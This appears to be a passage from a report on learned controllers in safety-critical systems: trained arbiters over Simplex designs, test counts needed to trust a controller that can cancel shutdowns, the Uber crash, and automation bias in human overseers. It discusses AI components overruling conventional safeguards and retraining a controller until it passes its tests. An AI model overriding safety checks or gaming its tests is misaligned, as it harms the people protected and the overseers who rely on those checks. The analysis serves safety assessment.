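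The arbiter lost 1 point if the drone left the permitted area and a smaller amount, $\alpha$, if it opened the parachute. If the penalty applies to every use, opening the parachute is worthwhile when the probability of leaving the area is greater than $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, for example, the arbiter should accept a risk of up to 10%. The designer therefore decides how cautious the arbiter is by choosing $\alpha$, and training only finds a rule that applies that decision.

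The one-way switch made training harder. Reinforcement learning usually involves trying actions at random, and a flight has hundreds or thousands of steps at which the arbiter could open the parachute. If it did so at random in 1% of steps, only about one flight in 150 would last 500 steps, and the arbiter would learn little about successful missions. The researchers needed a different way of exploring.

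They also chose an arbiter that adds up a few weighted quantities, such as the drone's velocity, the wind, and the direction and distance to the nearest boundary. They decided against a deep neural network because engineers could not easily verify it. An engineer can read the weighted sum and see why the arbiter opened the parachute. Lazarus and colleagues report that the arbiter consistently performed better than a baseline designed by people. But the training didn't prove that it always acts in time, so an engineer would have to establish that separately.

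Miller and colleagues try to provide such a guarantee. Their arbiter receives rewards for using the untrusted controller. To make safety take precedence, they change the rewards so that, in outline, the penalty for entering an unsafe state exceeds the most the arbiter could ever earn. If the best switching rule has a total reward of zero or more, it can't have entered an unsafe state. They report that in simulations with vehicles and aircraft in up to three dimensions, the method kept the system safe and, in most scenarios, used the untrusted controller significantly more than existing methods did.

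This guarantee is narrower than the one for ordinary Simplex. It applies to the best rule for a model with a finite number of states, and training may not find that rule. The model also includes how the system behaves under the untrusted controller, so engineers who retrain that controller must establish the guarantee again, whereas the ordinary Simplex proof doesn't depend on the learned controller.

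Newer work has not clearly moved towards learned arbiters. Nesti and colleagues write that engineers have to design the switching rule for each use. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), the learned controller has no authority over the override. It chooses a command and also chooses how long to hold it, while a conventional check predicts a critical quantity, such as an angle, at the end of that time. If the prediction is beyond a limit, a conventional backup takes over and the holding time drops to its minimum. The limit is low enough that the equipment can supply the force the backup needs.

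### How much evidence would a learned controller need?

Suppose developers claim that a learned controller would wrongly cancel no more than one needed shutdown in 10,000. They test it on $n$ occasions when a shutdown is needed, and it makes no mistakes. If its true failure probability is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^n$. The $3/n$ bound used earlier is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

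$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

To support a claimed failure rate of one in 10,000, the developers therefore need about 30,000 tests without a failure. If the controller fails once, they need about 47,000 tests in total, and if it fails twice, about 63,000.

Only occasions that need a shutdown count as tests. If dangerous over-pressure occurs once every ten years in a vessel, collecting 30,000 such occasions would take 300,000 years with one vessel, or 300 years with 1,000 identical vessels. A less demanding claim may be enough. The 300 tests that supported a limit of 1% in the earlier example would take three years with 1,000 vessels.

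Developers can simulate dangerous events much faster than they occur, but the calculation assumes that the tests are independent and representative. If they create 30,000 tests by slightly varying 300 recorded incidents, the results may provide little more evidence than 300 tests. Events missing from the simulator are a worse problem. Suppose a tenth of real dangers involve a fault that the simulator omits, and the controller fails in half of those. It could pass all 30,000 tests and still fail in 5% of real dangers.

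Test results apply only to the version tested, so retraining a controller can make its earlier results unusable. Suppose a controller passes 10,000 tests, its developers retrain it twice, and each new version passes another 10,000. The developers have 30,000 successful tests, but only 10,000 apply to the version in service. Those 10,000 support a claim of at most about three failures in 10,000. To pool the results, the developers would have to show that retraining had not made the controller worse. Adelard warns that updates to other equipment can also make the old tests less relevant.

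Retraining a controller until it passes its tests also makes a pass weaker evidence of safety. A version that fails once in 10,000 demands has a 5% chance of passing 30,000 tests. If developers retrain after each failed attempt, and every version has this same failure rate and passes or fails independently, there is a 64% chance that one of the first 20 will pass. An assessor therefore needs to know how many versions failed before one passed.

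The evidence is much easier to collect for a learned controller that can only add shutdowns, because its false alarms happen during normal operation, which is plentiful. Engineers can run it on ten vessels for a year without connecting it to the valves and count how often it would have shut them down. If the count is zero, they can be 95% confident that it would cause fewer than one needless shutdown per vessel every 3.3 years. They can't use the same method to measure how often a controller that can cancel shutdowns would do so wrongly, because they would have to wait for real dangers.

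### The Uber crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving under computer control killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its report in 2019.

The car was a modified Volvo with factory-fitted automatic emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever its own software was driving. According to the NTSB, this was partly because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other and partly because the car's brake module had not been designed to rank competing braking commands from the two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its own system active. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, but the simulations suggest that the disabled system could have made a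 large difference.

Uber's software first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its classification of her changed between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. With each change it discarded its record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Its design also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a marked crossing.

When the software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, the one-second delay described earlier suppressed hard braking. Even after the delay, the software would brake at its limit of 7 m/s² only if that could prevent the collision completely. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. The car hit Herzberg at about 39 mph. If the car had braked at that limit as soon as the software registered the emergency, and the brakes had responded instantly, it would have hit her at roughly 17 mph.

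This left the human operator as the main safeguard. The NTSB found that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop checking a system that usually works.

The crash shows what can happen when a developer removes a conventional safeguard without strong evidence that its own software is better at recognising emergencies, and relies on a person to replace the safeguard. Because Uber had no such evidence, the crash doesn't show that a learned controller should never overrule a conventional one.

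### Leaving the decision to a person

When an operator and an AI component disagree, Adelard expects the operator to make the final decision. In the arrangement it describes, the AI checks the operator's decisions and raises an alert when it would have chosen differently. This could catch mistakes in complex or monotonous work. But Adelard prefers the operator because nobody can demonstrate that the AI is reliable, which is not evidence that the operator will decide well.

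A person also needs time to work out which system is right and act, and the equipment then needs time to respond. The ten minutes at T2, or the 15 between valve adjustments at Yokkaichi, might be enough. Uber's operator would have had 1.2 seconds after the software registered the emergency, even if she had been watching the road.

The risk depends on what the equipment does while the person is deciding. Suppose the vessel's shutdown system fails in one of 100 real dangers, and an operator wrongly refuses one in ten necessary shutdowns, HSE's typical figure. If dangerous over-pressure occurs once in ten years and every shutdown needs the operator's consent, an accident happens about once in 92 years. If the system shuts down first and the operator decides only whether to restart, failures of the shutdown system alone would lead to an accident about once in 1,000 years. The operator could still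 restart the process too early, but would have more time to check. Shutting down first isn't an option for an aircraft in flight or a car in fast traffic.

A disagreement between two systems can be the signal for a person to take over. Ramakrishna and colleagues took their fixed blend from a design called *arguing machines*, in which two learned systems each predict a steering command and a human driver takes over if the predictions differ too much. However, if both systems make the same mistake, they won't alert the driver, and a driver who is rarely needed may not be ready.

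People also tend to accept what an automatic system recommends, which is known as *automation bias*. Stein (2026) reviews experiments on it in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*. In studies of clinicians using computer advice, the advice led them to change a correct answer to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of consultations. In one experiment, researchers gave trainee doctors wrong computer readings of heart traces, and the doctors' accuracy fell from 57% to 48%.

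In another study, accurate AI advice raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points. Adding explanations to the biased advice reduced the loss to 9.1 points, but the difference was not statistically significant. Showing operators the reasons for a learned controller's command may therefore not be enough for them to notice a mistake.

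Professional experience reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. In flight simulators, pilots shut down an engine in response to a false automatic alert after saying they would not. Stein also describes two incidents during the Iraq War in 2003 in which crews of the US Patriot missile system fired on friendly aircraft that the system had classified as threats, killing three people. A later analysis attributed the incidents to unwarranted trust in the system, which training had encouraged by putting too little emphasis on checking its classifications.

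Research suggests that training works better when operators experience failures introduced on purpose than when instructors only warn them that failures can happen. People who feel personally accountable for a decision make fewer errors of this kind, but requiring them to follow a procedure doesn't have the same effect. Adding a second person may not help either, since teams in one experiment were no better than individuals at responding to problems the automation didn't flag.

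These experiments mostly tested people with one source of automatic advice, not two that conflicted. A visible conflict might make an operator examine the evidence more carefully. But operators learn from experience which system is usually right. In the vessel with the drifting switch, the learned controller could be right to carry on ten times in eleven, so an operator who had learned to trust it might well side with it the one time the pressure was dangerous.
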